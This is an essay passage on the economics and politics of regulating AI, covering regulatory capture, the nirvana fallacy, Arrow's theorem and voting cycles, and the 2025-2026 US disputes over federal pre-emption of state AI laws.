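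An economist could satisfy symmetry by assuming that developers and officials are equally kind, but Brennan and Buchanan have a separate reason for assuming that both are selfish. They give the example of a client who wants a house. He chooses a builder with a good reputation, then has a lawyer draw up the contract as if the builder were a rogue. The client may trust the builder, but the contract is there to protect him if the builder turns out to be dishonest. Brennan and Buchanan conclude that anyone choosing the rules of government should assume somewhat worse motives than the average official has.

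Buchanan's advice to design rules that guard against bad officials is a good reason to put safeguards into an AI law, but it is not evidence of how an AI regulator would behave. Similarly, a contract can protect a client against a dishonest builder without being evidence that the builder is dishonest. The same reasoning applies to AI companies, since lawmakers who think most developers are responsible still have reason to write rules for one that isn't.

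Brennan and Buchanan acknowledge that planning for the worst also has a drawback. A constitutional requirement to balance the budget would restrain spendthrift politicians, but it might stop far-sighted ones from stabilising the economy. They accept that the assumption of selfishness needs some basis in fact, because it favours giving officials less discretion. They also list behaviour that is hard to explain under that assumption, such as voting in large elections and paying income tax voluntarily. Buchanan accepts that people in politics may act partly for what they consider the general interest, and claims only that ordinary incentives still matter to them.

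Other writers are more critical of the selfish model. *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Choice* argues that every existing defence of it in this field fails, including the argument from symmetry. *Romance or No Romance?* (2016) finds that Buchanan's own programme depends on people with an ethical attitude, who will defend good rules against those who want to bend them for gain. If nobody in politics ever acted on such a motive, it is hard to see who would uphold the constitutional limits that Buchanan recommends. The case against the ideal regulator needs only the weaker claim that incentives regularly pull officials away from the public interest, even if officials often resist.

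### Market failure in politics

David Friedman's *Market Failure* defines the term as a situation in which everyone correctly does what is best for himself and the result is worse for the group. In his main example, five thousand medieval spearmen face a cavalry charge, and most will live if they all stand firm. But one man's flight hardly weakens the line, and if the line breaks anyway, he is better off with a head start. Each man therefore has reason to run whatever the others do, so they all run and most die.

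Friedman thinks market failure is exceptional in markets and normal in politics. A baker collects most of the value of the bread in its price and pays for the flour and labour. Voters, legislators, lobbyists and judges almost never receive much of the benefit of their decisions or bear much of the cost. Someone who works to pass a law that benefits him at other people's expense is producing a negative externality, just as a polluter does. Friedman concludes that market failure is, on balance, an argument against government.

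The parallel with pollution is good, but the conclusion doesn't follow from how common the problem is in markets and in politics. A legislature considering AI has to compare this particular market with the officials who would regulate it. In the release example with 100 households, each licence causes total harm of 50.5, of which the developer bears 0.5, or about 1 per cent, so this market is one of the exceptions by Friedman's own definition. The officials who approve releases would also bear only a fraction of the consequences, but a small risk of losing office over a disaster might well make them more careful than the developer.

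That risk depends on voters noticing what officials do, and Anthony Downs explained in 1957 why most of them will not. In a passage that DBx (2017) quotes on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, Downs points out that each voter benefits from a well-informed electorate whether or not he is informed himself. His own knowledge makes no perceptible difference, because his vote will not decide the election. If the better of two AI policies is worth $1,000 to a voter, and she has a one-in-ten-million chance of casting the deciding vote, then finding out which policy is better is worth a hundredth of a cent to her.

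In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), Bryan Caplan argued that voters are wrong in systematic ways. Systematic mistakes do more damage than random ones, many of which would cancel out. A voter loses almost nothing by holding a false belief about economic policy, so he can keep whichever belief he finds most comfortable.

Officials can share the public's mistakes. Economists have used psychological research on bad decisions to justify more regulation, as Guerreiro and colleagues do with households that overlook the harm an algorithm does to them. W. Kip Viscusi and Ted Gayer, in Brookings' *Behavioral public choice*, reply that policymakers have the same biases as the public they respond to. They find that governments often build these biases into policy instead of overcoming them. Their examples include misjudged risks, too strong a dislike of losses and an unjustified aversion to risks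 whose odds are unclear. The odds of an AI catastrophe are very unclear, which gives some reason to expect regulators to be too cautious. But officials could also underestimate the risk, particularly once millions of people use a technology every day without harm.

Mancur Olson offered an explanation for why officials hear from some interests more than others. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), as quoted by Elinor Ostrom, he argued that self-interested people will not act for their group's common interest unless the group is quite small or something compels or rewards them individually. Suppose an AI rule would bring five companies $20 million each and cost 100 million consumers $2 each. The companies would gain $100 million in total, and consumers would lose $200 million. Any one of the companies could profitably spend several million dollars lobbying for the rule even if the other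 four did nothing, but saving $2 would not be worth an evening of a consumer's time.

Olson's theory explains the lobbying well, but taken literally it also implies that large voluntary movements for a public good should hardly exist. The environmental movement that Tabarrok describes is one counterexample. The theory is more plausible if it claims only that small groups with a lot at stake find it easier to organise.

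Lobbying also uses up resources. Rent-seeking is the spending of resources to gain wealth through political favour rather than production. Buchanan (2003), in *Public Choice*, traces the idea to a 1967 paper by Gordon Tullock and the name to Anne Krueger in 1974. If a government offers one exclusive AI licence worth $100 million, ten equally matched companies might each spend $8 million pursuing it. Together they would spend $80 million competing for the licence, on top of whatever harm the monopoly does. Buchanan leaves open how to tell rent-seeking from lobbying for an interest that the public really shares. This is especially hard in AI, because a company that campaigns for safety tests its smaller rivals cannot afford may be doing both.

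### Buying and selling regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler treated regulation as something that industries demand and politicians supply. He rejected the view that governments regulate mainly to protect the public and sometimes do it badly. "As a rule," he wrote, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit.

An industry can ask the state for cash subsidies, limits on new competitors, measures against substitutes (as when butter producers want margarine suppressed) or fixed prices. Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to try to keep competitors out. Cash subsidies are less attractive than they seem, because new firms will enter the industry to share them. American quotas on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year, although the industry would have valued $2.5 billion in cash just as highly.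 The refiners preferred quotas because they would have had to share the cash with new firms.

Industries give political parties votes and resources in return for regulation that favours them. Each favour costs most voters too little to affect how they vote, while an industry may work hard to replace a legislator who refuses it. Stigler therefore saw little point in criticising regulators for serving the industries they regulate. In his view, changing how a commission behaves would require changing its political support and rewarding its members for something other than serving the industry.

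Stigler's best evidence concerns trucks, which were taking freight from the railways by the early 1930s. Every American state limited their size and weight. Stigler predicted that the limits would be strictest where rail journeys were short, because trucks competed best over short distances, and looser where many farmers owned trucks or the roads were good. All three patterns appeared for four-wheeled trucks, and together they accounted for about half of the variation between states. In an especially blatant case, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

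Good roads are also a public-interest reason to allow heavier trucks, so even this result suggests a mixture of motives. Stigler's other test produced weaker evidence. He expected larger and more urban occupations to obtain licensing laws earlier, but more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant, and he admitted the results were "not robust".

Readers now associate Stigler's article with regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in it. A ProMarket retrospective calls the claim that regulation serves industry "as a rule" an overstatement and the article's most notable weakness.

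Sam Peltzman, Stigler's student and later his colleague, came to a similar view. In passages quoted in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he calls Stigler's 1971 theory of the captured regulator "overstated but highly provocative". The theory fits trucking and occupational licences. But industries fought the rules on pollution, worker safety and consumer products that spread in the 1970s, and later that decade the government deregulated transport and stockbroking despite significant industry resistance.

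Peltzman had already revised the theory in 1976, with a model of a regulator who wants political support from both producers and consumers. Cutting the price slightly below the level that maximises an industry's profit costs producers almost nothing but still benefits consumers. A regulator who cares at all about consumers' support will therefore set a lower price than the industry wants. In this model, regulation serves organised interests, but no single interest gets everything it wants.

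Fifty years after Stigler's article, Peltzman proposed treating the creation of a regulator separately from its operation. He argues that industries often resist a regulator's creation and then play a prominent part in what it does. If that is right, we can infer little from AI companies' opposition to a bill about whom the resulting agency will serve ten years later.

The theory is less clear about which companies would benefit. Stigler expected politics to help small companies, because they have more influence in a legislature than in a market. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 per cent of their daily oil input and the largest 3.8 per cent. Peltzman points to rules that favour large companies, such as drug approval, because they can bear the high costs more easily. Small AI developers might therefore do well if the government shared out something scarce, such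 as subsidised computing power, but badly if every developer had to pay for the same expensive safety evaluation.

### The nirvana approach in AI policy

In 1969, Harold Demsetz attacked what he called the "nirvana approach" to arguing for regulation. His target was Arrow, who had argued that free enterprise invests too little in invention, so the government or some other body not run for profit should finance it. The Fraser Institute chapter sets out the three fallacies Demsetz found in this argument.

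Harold Demsetz called one fallacy in Arrow's argument "the grass is always greener". Arrow had found faults in the market, but nobody can tell from examining the market alone whether a government would do better.

Another fallacy Demsetz identified was the "free lunch", which means calling a market inefficient because it lacks something, without asking what that thing would cost to provide. Mining companies leave some iron ore in the ground because digging it up costs too much, and nobody calls mining inefficient for that reason. Demsetz thought some risks similarly go uninsured because insuring them would cost too much.

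Demsetz called the remaining fallacy "people could be different". Insured people tend to take less care, which is one reason insurers refuse to cover some risks. Demsetz treated this carelessness as a cost like any other. Anyone who calls the missing insurance a market failure is comparing the real market with one whose customers take more care than real people do.

The free-lunch objection can justify too much. The chapter describes the absence of many insurance-like contracts as a market success, because markets eliminate whatever costs more than it is worth. By that reasoning, if the neighbours of a polluting factory have not paid it to stop, bargaining must have cost more than it was worth, so the pollution is efficient. The same reasoning would excuse every law that a government has failed to pass. Demsetz is more convincing when he asks for a comparison, since a government might limit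 the pollution at a lower cost than thousands of neighbours would incur by bargaining.

The legal scholar Jiawei Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, looks for the same fallacies in AI policy. Some people demand human oversight because AI makes mistakes, without checking whether human overseers make more. Others call for licensing, audits or regulatory sandboxes because companies are driven by profit, without showing that governments have the necessary expertise, information and speed. Zhang regards both arguments as versions of the "grass is always greener" fallacy.

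His example of the free lunch is Article 4 of China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI, which he reads as a zero-risk standard. He argues that no provider could meet it, so companies make their chatbots refuse requests and users lose answers they wanted. His examples of "people could be different" are proposals for a legal duty on language models to tell the truth, when people speak carelessly too, and demands that AI systems explain their decisions more fully than any human could.

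Zhang says that he "does not challenge any specific proposal conclusion", and his examples don't challenge one either. Licensing could still work even if an argument for it leaves out the government's weaknesses. Guerreiro and colleagues, for example, assume an almost ideal regulator in their case for a trial followed by approval. An agency with less expertise would achieve less than they calculate, but it might still do better than the market.

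Zhang's discussion of the Chinese measures comes closest to showing that a policy is wrong, because he names a specific drawback. But he measures neither that drawback nor the harm the rules prevent. He also says that the policymakers did not realise what the standard would do, although they may have known and decided that the benefits justified silent chatbots.

The double-standard argument is weaker. A chatbot may repeat to millions of people an error that a careless speaker would make to a few, and its developer may be able to fix the error for all of them at once. A higher standard for machines could therefore be reasonable even if nobody can meet it perfectly. Zhang partly accepts this when he asks regulators to identify how AI magnifies existing risks.

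Zhang also comes close to committing the first fallacy in reverse. He writes that AI companies under sufficient market pressure will make their systems safer "automatically, voluntarily, and continuously". He thinks self-regulation works particularly well where users can see the improvement. That seems right for a chatbot that gives wrong answers, but external harms fall on people who aren't customers, so the argument doesn't show that companies would reduce them.

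### Two less than ideal officials

The example of the irreversible release, in which each licence is worth 10 before external harm, can show what happens when the official has aims other than maximising welfare. At an external variance of 0.5, a licence gains the developer 9.5 but leaves society 40.5 worse off, so a welfare maximiser would refuse it.

Suppose instead that the official hopes to work for the developer one day. To society's payoff she adds the developer's payoff multiplied by a weight w, so she approves the release if

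−40.5 + 9.5w ≥ 0.

She therefore approves when w is above about 4.3. Society's payoff already includes the developer's gain once, so at that threshold she values the gain about 5.3 times as highly as anyone else's. A much smaller bias is enough for her to approve a release that is only slightly harmful. At a variance of 0.15, society loses 5.15 per licence and the developer gains 9.85, so she approves when w is just over 0.5.

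Another official might expect the public to blame her for any harm and give her no credit for the benefits. At a variance of 0.05, a licence brings benefits of 10 and total harm of 5.05, so it is worth 4.95 to society. If she counts the harm twice, she gets 10 − 10.1 = −0.1 and refuses. Selling to all 100 households would have been worth 495.

Both officials respond to incentives as public-choice economists would expect, but they make opposite mistakes. So the theory does not predict in general whether AI regulation will be too strict or too lax. Such a prediction would require knowing who can reward the officials and which mistakes the public would notice.

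The two officials also differ in how they compare with an unregulated market. The one who favours the developer approves only releases that the developer would have made anyway, so at worst she leaves society where the market would have, apart from the cost of her agency and the lobbying. The cautious one can do worse than the market, because she prevents a release worth 495, but she also refuses the harmful one, which saves society 4,050. If these are the only two kinds of release and she refuses both, the market does better only when more than about 89 per cent of releases are the beneficial kind.

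Favouring the industry becomes more dangerous when there is a rival to keep out, as Stigler's theory would suggest. Suppose a new company wants to release an algorithm worth 4.95 per licence to society, counting everyone's gains and losses, including 5 in lost profit for an established developer. An official who gives that lost profit an additional weight of 1 values the release at 4.95 − 5 = −0.05 and refuses it. Her refusal leaves society worse off than the market would have, and it requires far less bias than approving the harmful release did. She could also say she refused on grounds of safety, and the public would have trouble telling her from the cautious official.

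## Why a government may have no single aim to maximise

Both biased officials in the last example knew what they wanted and chose consistently. Public-spirited replacements would remove the bias, but they would still need a ranking of policies. Social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions from their members' preferences, gives reasons to doubt that citizens' preferences can be combined into one.

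A government may have no single aim to maximise for three separate reasons, which people often confuse. Arrow proved that no fair rule can turn every possible set of individual preferences into a consistent ranking for society. Political scientists add that real legislatures don't calculate such a ranking even where one exists. And a government consists of many bodies with different aims. These problems can occur separately. A benevolent dictator would have no rival bodies to deal with, but would still have to decide how to weigh one citizen's wishes against another's. Even if every citizen wanted the same AI law, a court could still strike it down.

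### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow published the theorem in 1951. In his setup, each citizen ranks the available policies from best to worst, and a procedure combines these rankings into a single ranking for society. That ranking must be consistent, so if it puts licensing above liability and liability above no rule, it must also put licensing above no rule.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists four further conditions. Unrestricted domain requires the rule to work for any coherent rankings citizens might have. Weak Pareto requires society to prefer one policy to another whenever everyone does. Non-dictatorship forbids a rule under which one person's preferences always become society's. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires society's ranking of two policies to depend only on how citizens rank those two. Arrow proved that if there are at least three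 policies and more than one citizen, no rule meets all the conditions.

Majority voting is the obvious rule to try. Suppose a legislature has three blocs of equal size and three options: license frontier AI, make developers strictly liable (so they pay for harm even if they were careful), or pass no new rule.

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety advocates | Licensing | Liability | No rule |
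| Market liberals | Liability | No rule | Licensing |
| Allies of large firms | No rule | Licensing | Liability |

The third bloc has reason to rank licensing above liability, because a licensing scheme would at least keep out smaller rivals, while courts could take the most money from the richest firms. Licensing beats liability by two blocs to one, liability beats no rule by two to one, and no rule beats licensing by two to one. Each bloc's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle of the kind the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century.

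The central step of Arrow's proof shows why a cleverer rule can't solve the problem, and the same three blocs can illustrate it. Call a group decisive if society adopts every preference that all its members share, whatever everyone else thinks. By weak Pareto, the whole population is decisive. Suppose the safety advocates and the market liberals together are also decisive. Both prefer liability to no rule, so society does too. Society must still rank licensing against these two options.

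If the government's ranking puts licensing below liability, the market liberals have prevailed over both other blocs, which prefer licensing. If it doesn't, licensing must come above no rule, and the safety advocates have prevailed over both other blocs, which prefer no rule. By independence, whichever bloc prevails would do so on the same pair of policies however anyone ranked the remaining one, and Arrow showed that a group with this power over one pair has it over all of them. Every decisive group of two or more people therefore contains a smaller decisive group. Repeating the argument eventually leaves one decisive person, who is a dictator.

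Some rules avoid this by giving up independence. If each bloc gives two points to its first choice and one to its second, all three options tie at three points, which is a consistent ranking but not a useful one. Now suppose somebody proposes a fourth option, licensing with a pointless extra form, and every bloc ranks it just below ordinary licensing. With three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, licensing gets six, no rule five, liability four and the new option three. The new option has broken the tie in favour of licensing, even though no bloc has changed how it ranks the original three.

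Arrow's theorem allows for some sets of preferences that produce no cycle. In 1948 the Scottish economist Duncan Black identified a common case in which majority voting works, known as single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged in a line so that each voter has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it on either side. The middle voter's favourite then beats every other option.

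With three options on a line, voters with single-peaked preferences never rank the middle one last. In the cycle above, each option is some bloc's last choice, so no order of the options makes every bloc's preferences single-peaked. *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* (Morreau 2014) leaves this point to readers as an exercise. But if the allies of large firms preferred liability to licensing, the blocs would line up from strict to lax and liability would beat both alternatives. The cycle arises only because this bloc judges licensing by whom it protects as well as by how strict it is. If Stigler was right that established firms value rules that keep rivals out, disputes over AI will often be about whom a rule protects as well as how strict it is, and Black's condition will be harder to meet.

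### Strength of preference

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only the order in which people rank policies. Under such rules, a group that licensing would ruin counts the same as one that mildly dislikes it. The welfare functions in the first section use levels of well-being instead, so the theorem does not cover them.

In 1955, John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up well-being. He assumed that every citizen chooses between risky options by expected utility, multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. He also assumed that the government does the same with the same probabilities, and is indifferent between two options whenever all citizens are. He proved that such a government must be maximising a weighted sum of the citizens' utilities, W = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ, which always ranks options consistently.

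The blocs in the cycle can illustrate this. Each bloc's favourite option has a value of 10 and its least favourite 0. For their second choices, suppose the safety advocates value liability at 6, the market liberals value no rule at 8, and the allies of large firms value licensing at 7. Licensing then totals 17, liability 16 and no rule 18, so no rule wins. But if the safety advocates have twice as much at stake as each of the other blocs, their values double, and licensing wins with 27, against 22 for liability and 18 for no rule.

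So the ranking exists once someone has compared the blocs' stakes. Neither Harsanyi's theorem nor ballots provide that comparison, and asking the blocs would not help much, since each has reason to exaggerate. Governments routinely make such comparisons, for example when they value a life saved at the same amount for rich and poor. That judgement is defensible, but it comes from officials rather than from citizens' preferences, and a different one could reverse the choice between licensing and no rule.

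### Agreeing on a rule for opposite reasons

Harsanyi also assumed that everyone uses the same probabilities. This is a poor assumption for AI. Hinton and LeCun, for example, disagree about how dangerous AI is, even though both may want to avoid the danger. A government would need to combine citizens' beliefs as well as their values.

Suppose Congress is considering a licensing law for frontier AI, and only two groups matter, the public and established developers. If frontier AI is dangerous, the law protects the public but forces the developers to suspend their models. If frontier AI is harmless, the law deprives the public of cheaper products but protects the developers from competition.

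| Group | Effect of the law if AI is dangerous | Effect of the law if AI is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Public | +10 | −20 |
| Established developers | −20 | +10 |
| Total | −10 | −10 |

The public thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that AI is dangerous, so it expects to gain (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 20) = 7 from the law. The developers think the chance is only 10 per cent, and they also expect to gain 7. Everyone supports the law, yet it lowers total well-being by 10 whether AI is dangerous or not.

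The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. The groups agree on the law only because they disagree about the facts, and at least one group is badly wrong. A government that gave both groups equal weight and used any single probability would reject the law, even though everybody wants it.

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1979 that this conflict is general. They considered procedures that derive society's probabilities from citizens' probabilities and society's values from citizens' values. They proved that, unless one person dictates, any such procedure will override a unanimous preference in some populations. Mongin proved a related result in 1995 for a single population whose members differ enough in their beliefs and values. If its government has one coherent set of beliefs and values and respects every unanimous preference, that set must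 be the same as one citizen's.

The natural reply is that a government shouldn't respect spurious unanimity. In 2004 Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed that it should defer to unanimous preferences only where people agree on the relevant probabilities. The impossibility then disappears, and society's probability becomes a weighted average of individual ones. That seems the right way to weaken the condition, but somebody must choose the weights. If the public and the developers count equally in the example, the government puts the chance of danger at 50 per cent, which neither group believes. Guerreiro and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the planner already has beliefs of its own and using those.

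A milder version of this problem already affects American AI policy. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a discussion in Washington on 1 December at which every speaker wanted more oversight of AI. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, wanted a national standard so that companies would not face different requirements in each state. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wanted Congress to match the strongest protections that any state has passed. A poll on whether the country needs a federal AI law could count both men as supporters, even though Butler might well oppose the law Schruers wants.

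### The order of the votes

A legislature with cyclical preferences still reaches decisions because it votes on a few proposals in some order and then stops, and with the three blocs above, that order determines the result.

| First vote | Winner | Final opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing against liability | Licensing | No rule | No rule |
| Liability against no rule | Liability | Licensing | Licensing |
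| No rule against licensing | No rule | Liability | Liability |

The option that enters last wins, so a chair with agenda control, the power to decide what comes to a vote and when, can obtain any of the three results without changing anyone's mind.

Blocs that foresee this can vote tactically. If the option of no rule is voted on last, the safety advocates know that licensing would lose to it, giving them their worst outcome. They do better by supporting liability in the first vote, because liability would beat no rule in the final one. When all the blocs reason this way, the three orders in the table lead to liability, no rule and licensing respectively. The chair can still get any result, but has to choose a different order.

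Congress usually votes on amendments first and on passing the bill last, so members choose between the amended bill and no new law only at the end. If the blocs voted sincerely, no bill would pass, even though two of the three would prefer liability to no new law.

A chair can also prevent a vote. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill to regulate frontier AI developers, in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent it to committee, where it remained in the autumn. Most bills that stay in committee never get a vote in the full House, so nobody finds out how the members would rank them.

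If three voters ranked three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6 per cent, would produce a cycle. In a very large electorate, the chance would be about 9 per cent. Real preferences aren't random, and a shared sense of left and right makes cycles rarer. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), the political scientist Gerry Mackie re-examined the cycles that William Riker and others had reported, many of them in American history. He argued that nearly all of these reports rested on mistakes about what the people involved had wanted.

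Mackie's work is a good reason not to assume that a disputed AI bill involves a hidden voting cycle, but it gives less support for treating the legislature as a welfare maximiser. A policy can beat every alternative by a majority and still lower total well-being, for instance if two blocs each gain 1 and the third loses 10. Majority voting ignores the size of gains and losses, so even a legislature without cycles isn't calculating the sum Harsanyi described.

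Buchanan objected to Arrow's whole approach in 1954. He argued that only individuals have preferences, so there is no reason to expect society to have a consistent ranking, and that calling a society irrational for lacking one treats it as a person. He even saw some merit in voting cycles, because when majorities shift, a group that loses one vote can win a later one, and no group has to live permanently under another's rule.

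The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Solomonic Judgment vs Sophists, Economists and Calculators* points out that societies still have to choose, even if they do so through disorganised processes and without a group mind. Buchanan could accept that. His objection makes Arrow's theorem less alarming for democracy, but it doesn't help the ideal regulator, which needs the ranking that Buchanan thought society could do without. His defence of shifting majorities also works better for decisions that a later majority can reverse, such as a licensing law, than for those that risk an irreversible catastrophe.

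### Congress, the White House and the states

The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle applied this reasoning to the law in his 1992 article "Congress Is a 'They,' Not an 'It'". Judges often ask what Congress intended by an unclear law. Shepsle argued that the question has no answer, because members vote for the same bill for different reasons and a different agenda might have produced a different majority. Manning (2015) writes in *Inside Congress's Mind* that several otherwise opposed schools of legal thought agree that Congress has no actual intention on the hard questions that reach the courts.

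Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, accepts Shepsle's conclusion but rejects the argument for it, because groups can share an intention without adding up their members' intentions. Corporations do this through a structure of delegation, which Doerfler thinks Congress lacks. *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy* goes further and dismisses "cheap intent skepticism", on the grounds that groups like Congress plainly act and make decisions.

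A welfare maximiser must rank outcomes consistently, but a legislature can pass clear laws without doing so. It can pass one law this year and another next year, even if no single ranking of outcomes would justify both. Doerfler's comparison suggests that an agency under one head could come closer to having a consistent aim. Such an agency would still share power with the rest of the government, as the dispute over state AI laws illustrates.

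The dispute is about pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That November, President Trump still insisted that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement declaring that existing federal rules already override conflicting state laws. EPIC replied that the commission has no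 power to pre-empt state law.

Many states continued to pursue AI regulation despite Trump's attempt to block it. State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans were among the sponsors, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously to require developers of the largest models to hire independent auditors.

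Colorado moved the other way in May, when it replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law that, in EPIC's view, dropped many important safety requirements. Broadband Breakfast reported that Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the old law, though the Associated Press saw no sign in June that the White House had taken a state to court. No judge had ruled when Colorado changed its law, so it is hard to say how much the federal pressure mattered.

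Members of Congress were divided. In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft law that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that a leading House Democrat had undercut the draft within a week.

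The two sponsors then introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (July 2026) explains that the bill would stop states from placing new duties on developers for independent audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. It names laws from California, New York and Illinois as targets. On 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan, a principal author of the bill, reversed her position on this central question. She published a new version of the summary that called for "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would survive.

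The White House and the Senate were also pursuing different approaches to AI. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That same month, the administration announced an accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

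By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law pre-empting state AI rules. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless members reintroduce it. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will use hearings and subpoenas to investigate how executive agencies have handled AI. Congress would then be investigating the executive branch over AI while both are trying to regulate it.

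A government can lack a single aim even without a voting cycle. Suppose the new House prefers floor pre-emption to no federal law, and no federal law to a ceiling that would stop states from going further, while the president has the opposite ranking. Each ranking is consistent, but each side can block the other's favourite, so the result is no federal law. That outcome is neither side's first choice, and it depends more on how many bodies must consent to a law than on anyone's view of what is best.

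The result isn't necessarily bad. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah who opposes broad pre-emption, told the December panel that states are "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments Congress can learn from. Schruers answered that conflicting rules are especially costly for small businesses. Either could be right, but an economist who models "the government" as one agent leaves out their disagreement.

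Even if the FRONTIER Act passed as introduced, power would remain divided. A new under secretary of commerce would license private organisations to assess the largest developers. An organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could suspend the model, and the developer could challenge the order in court. The federal attorney general and participating state attorneys general could seek penalties for violations of the act's other duties.

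The bill also contains something close to a welfare test. The private assessors would have to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's "anticipated benefits" to "outweigh its catastrophic risk". The July summary gives no method for comparing benefits to users with risks to everyone else, and does not specify whose estimate of the risk to use. Two careful assessors could therefore agree on everything they observed about a model and still reach opposite verdicts.

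### Choosing without a complete ranking

The difficulty of combining many people's preferences and beliefs into one consistent judgement, known as the aggregation problem, rules out some common ways of defending a policy. To claim that an AI law maximises social welfare, an economist must say how much each group's well-being counts and whose probabilities the calculation uses. A legislature can't settle the matter by pointing to a majority vote, because a different option might have won if the votes had been taken in another order.

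This does not mean that government should leave AI alone. Having no rule was one of the three options in the cycle, and it lost to liability by two to one. Opponents of regulation who cite Arrow's theorem would also need to explain why the outcome of an unregulated market deserves more respect than the outcome of a vote, since the market does not rank outcomes for society either.

Many policies are also clearly better or worse under a wide range of values and beliefs. In the irreversible release from the second section, each licence benefits the developer by 9.5 and harms the 100 households by 50 in total. Anyone who adds up well-being would refuse the release unless they gave the developer's gain more than about five times the weight of the households' losses. With equal weights, they would refuse it unless they thought the external harm was less than about a fifth of society's estimate.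 Citizens who disagree about both fairness and the facts could therefore still agree to stop this release, though they would find it much harder to agree on whether a trial should have four testers or six.

A legislature can also look for measures that nearly every bloc prefers to doing nothing. If each of the three blocs wants developers to report serious incidents, whatever else the legislature decides, a separate vote on reporting will pass despite the cycle over licensing and liability.

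Existing laws and proposals already overlap in this way. California and New York require developers of large models to have protocols for preventing a catastrophe, and the Illinois bill builds on their laws. Fiefia's proposal in Utah and the FRONTIER Act would both make companies publish such protocols and report incidents. These measures seem to appeal to very different blocs, since their supporters include a Utah Republican, an almost unanimous Illinois legislature and sponsors from both parties in Congress.

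Legislators may agree on a measure and still fail to pass it, because they often combine it with something more divisive. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the Obernolte–Trahan draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it pre-empts state laws. Separating the safety framework from the pre-emption could win over critics like him, but might lose the votes of members who accept new duties for developers only in exchange for a single national standard.

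Broad support for a policy can also be misleading. In 2014, Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong proposed judging a policy by each group's beliefs in turn, and by every average of those beliefs, and accepting a verdict only if it is the same each time. By this test, the licensing law in the earlier example is a bad policy, because it causes a total loss of 10 whichever beliefs are used.

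Incident reporting would probably pass. People who fear AI support it because they expect the reports to reveal danger, while sceptics support it because they expect the reports to show that the fears are exaggerated. The information is useful whichever group is right. If reporting costs 1 in total, and is worth 20 if AI is dangerous and 2 if it isn't, it produces a net gain under both groups' beliefs.

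Measures that pass this test and suit nearly every bloc are likely to be mild, because a strict rule usually makes some group worse off. They may also harm people with no bloc in the legislature, such as the foreign households in the earlier example. If the danger from AI is severe, reporting alone will not be enough, and a government that goes further will have to override some citizens' preferences and reject some citizens' estimates of the risk.

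## The case for regulating AI through an imperfect government

Someone can accept most of what public-choice economists say about government officials and still want those officials to regulate AI. Several readers took this view when Tabarrok posted his argument on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. They agreed that governments get things wrong, but thought this did little to settle the question, because the companies that would otherwise make the decisions have bad incentives too.

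### The argument below Tabarrok's post

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that Tabarrok was explaining government failure to people who already knew about it. They wanted regulation anyway, he wrote, because "worlds that don't regulate AGI are even more doomed". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) He compared regulation to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it. He also recalled telling colleagues that capture was the most likely outcome, and that this had made him wonder whether their work was helping.

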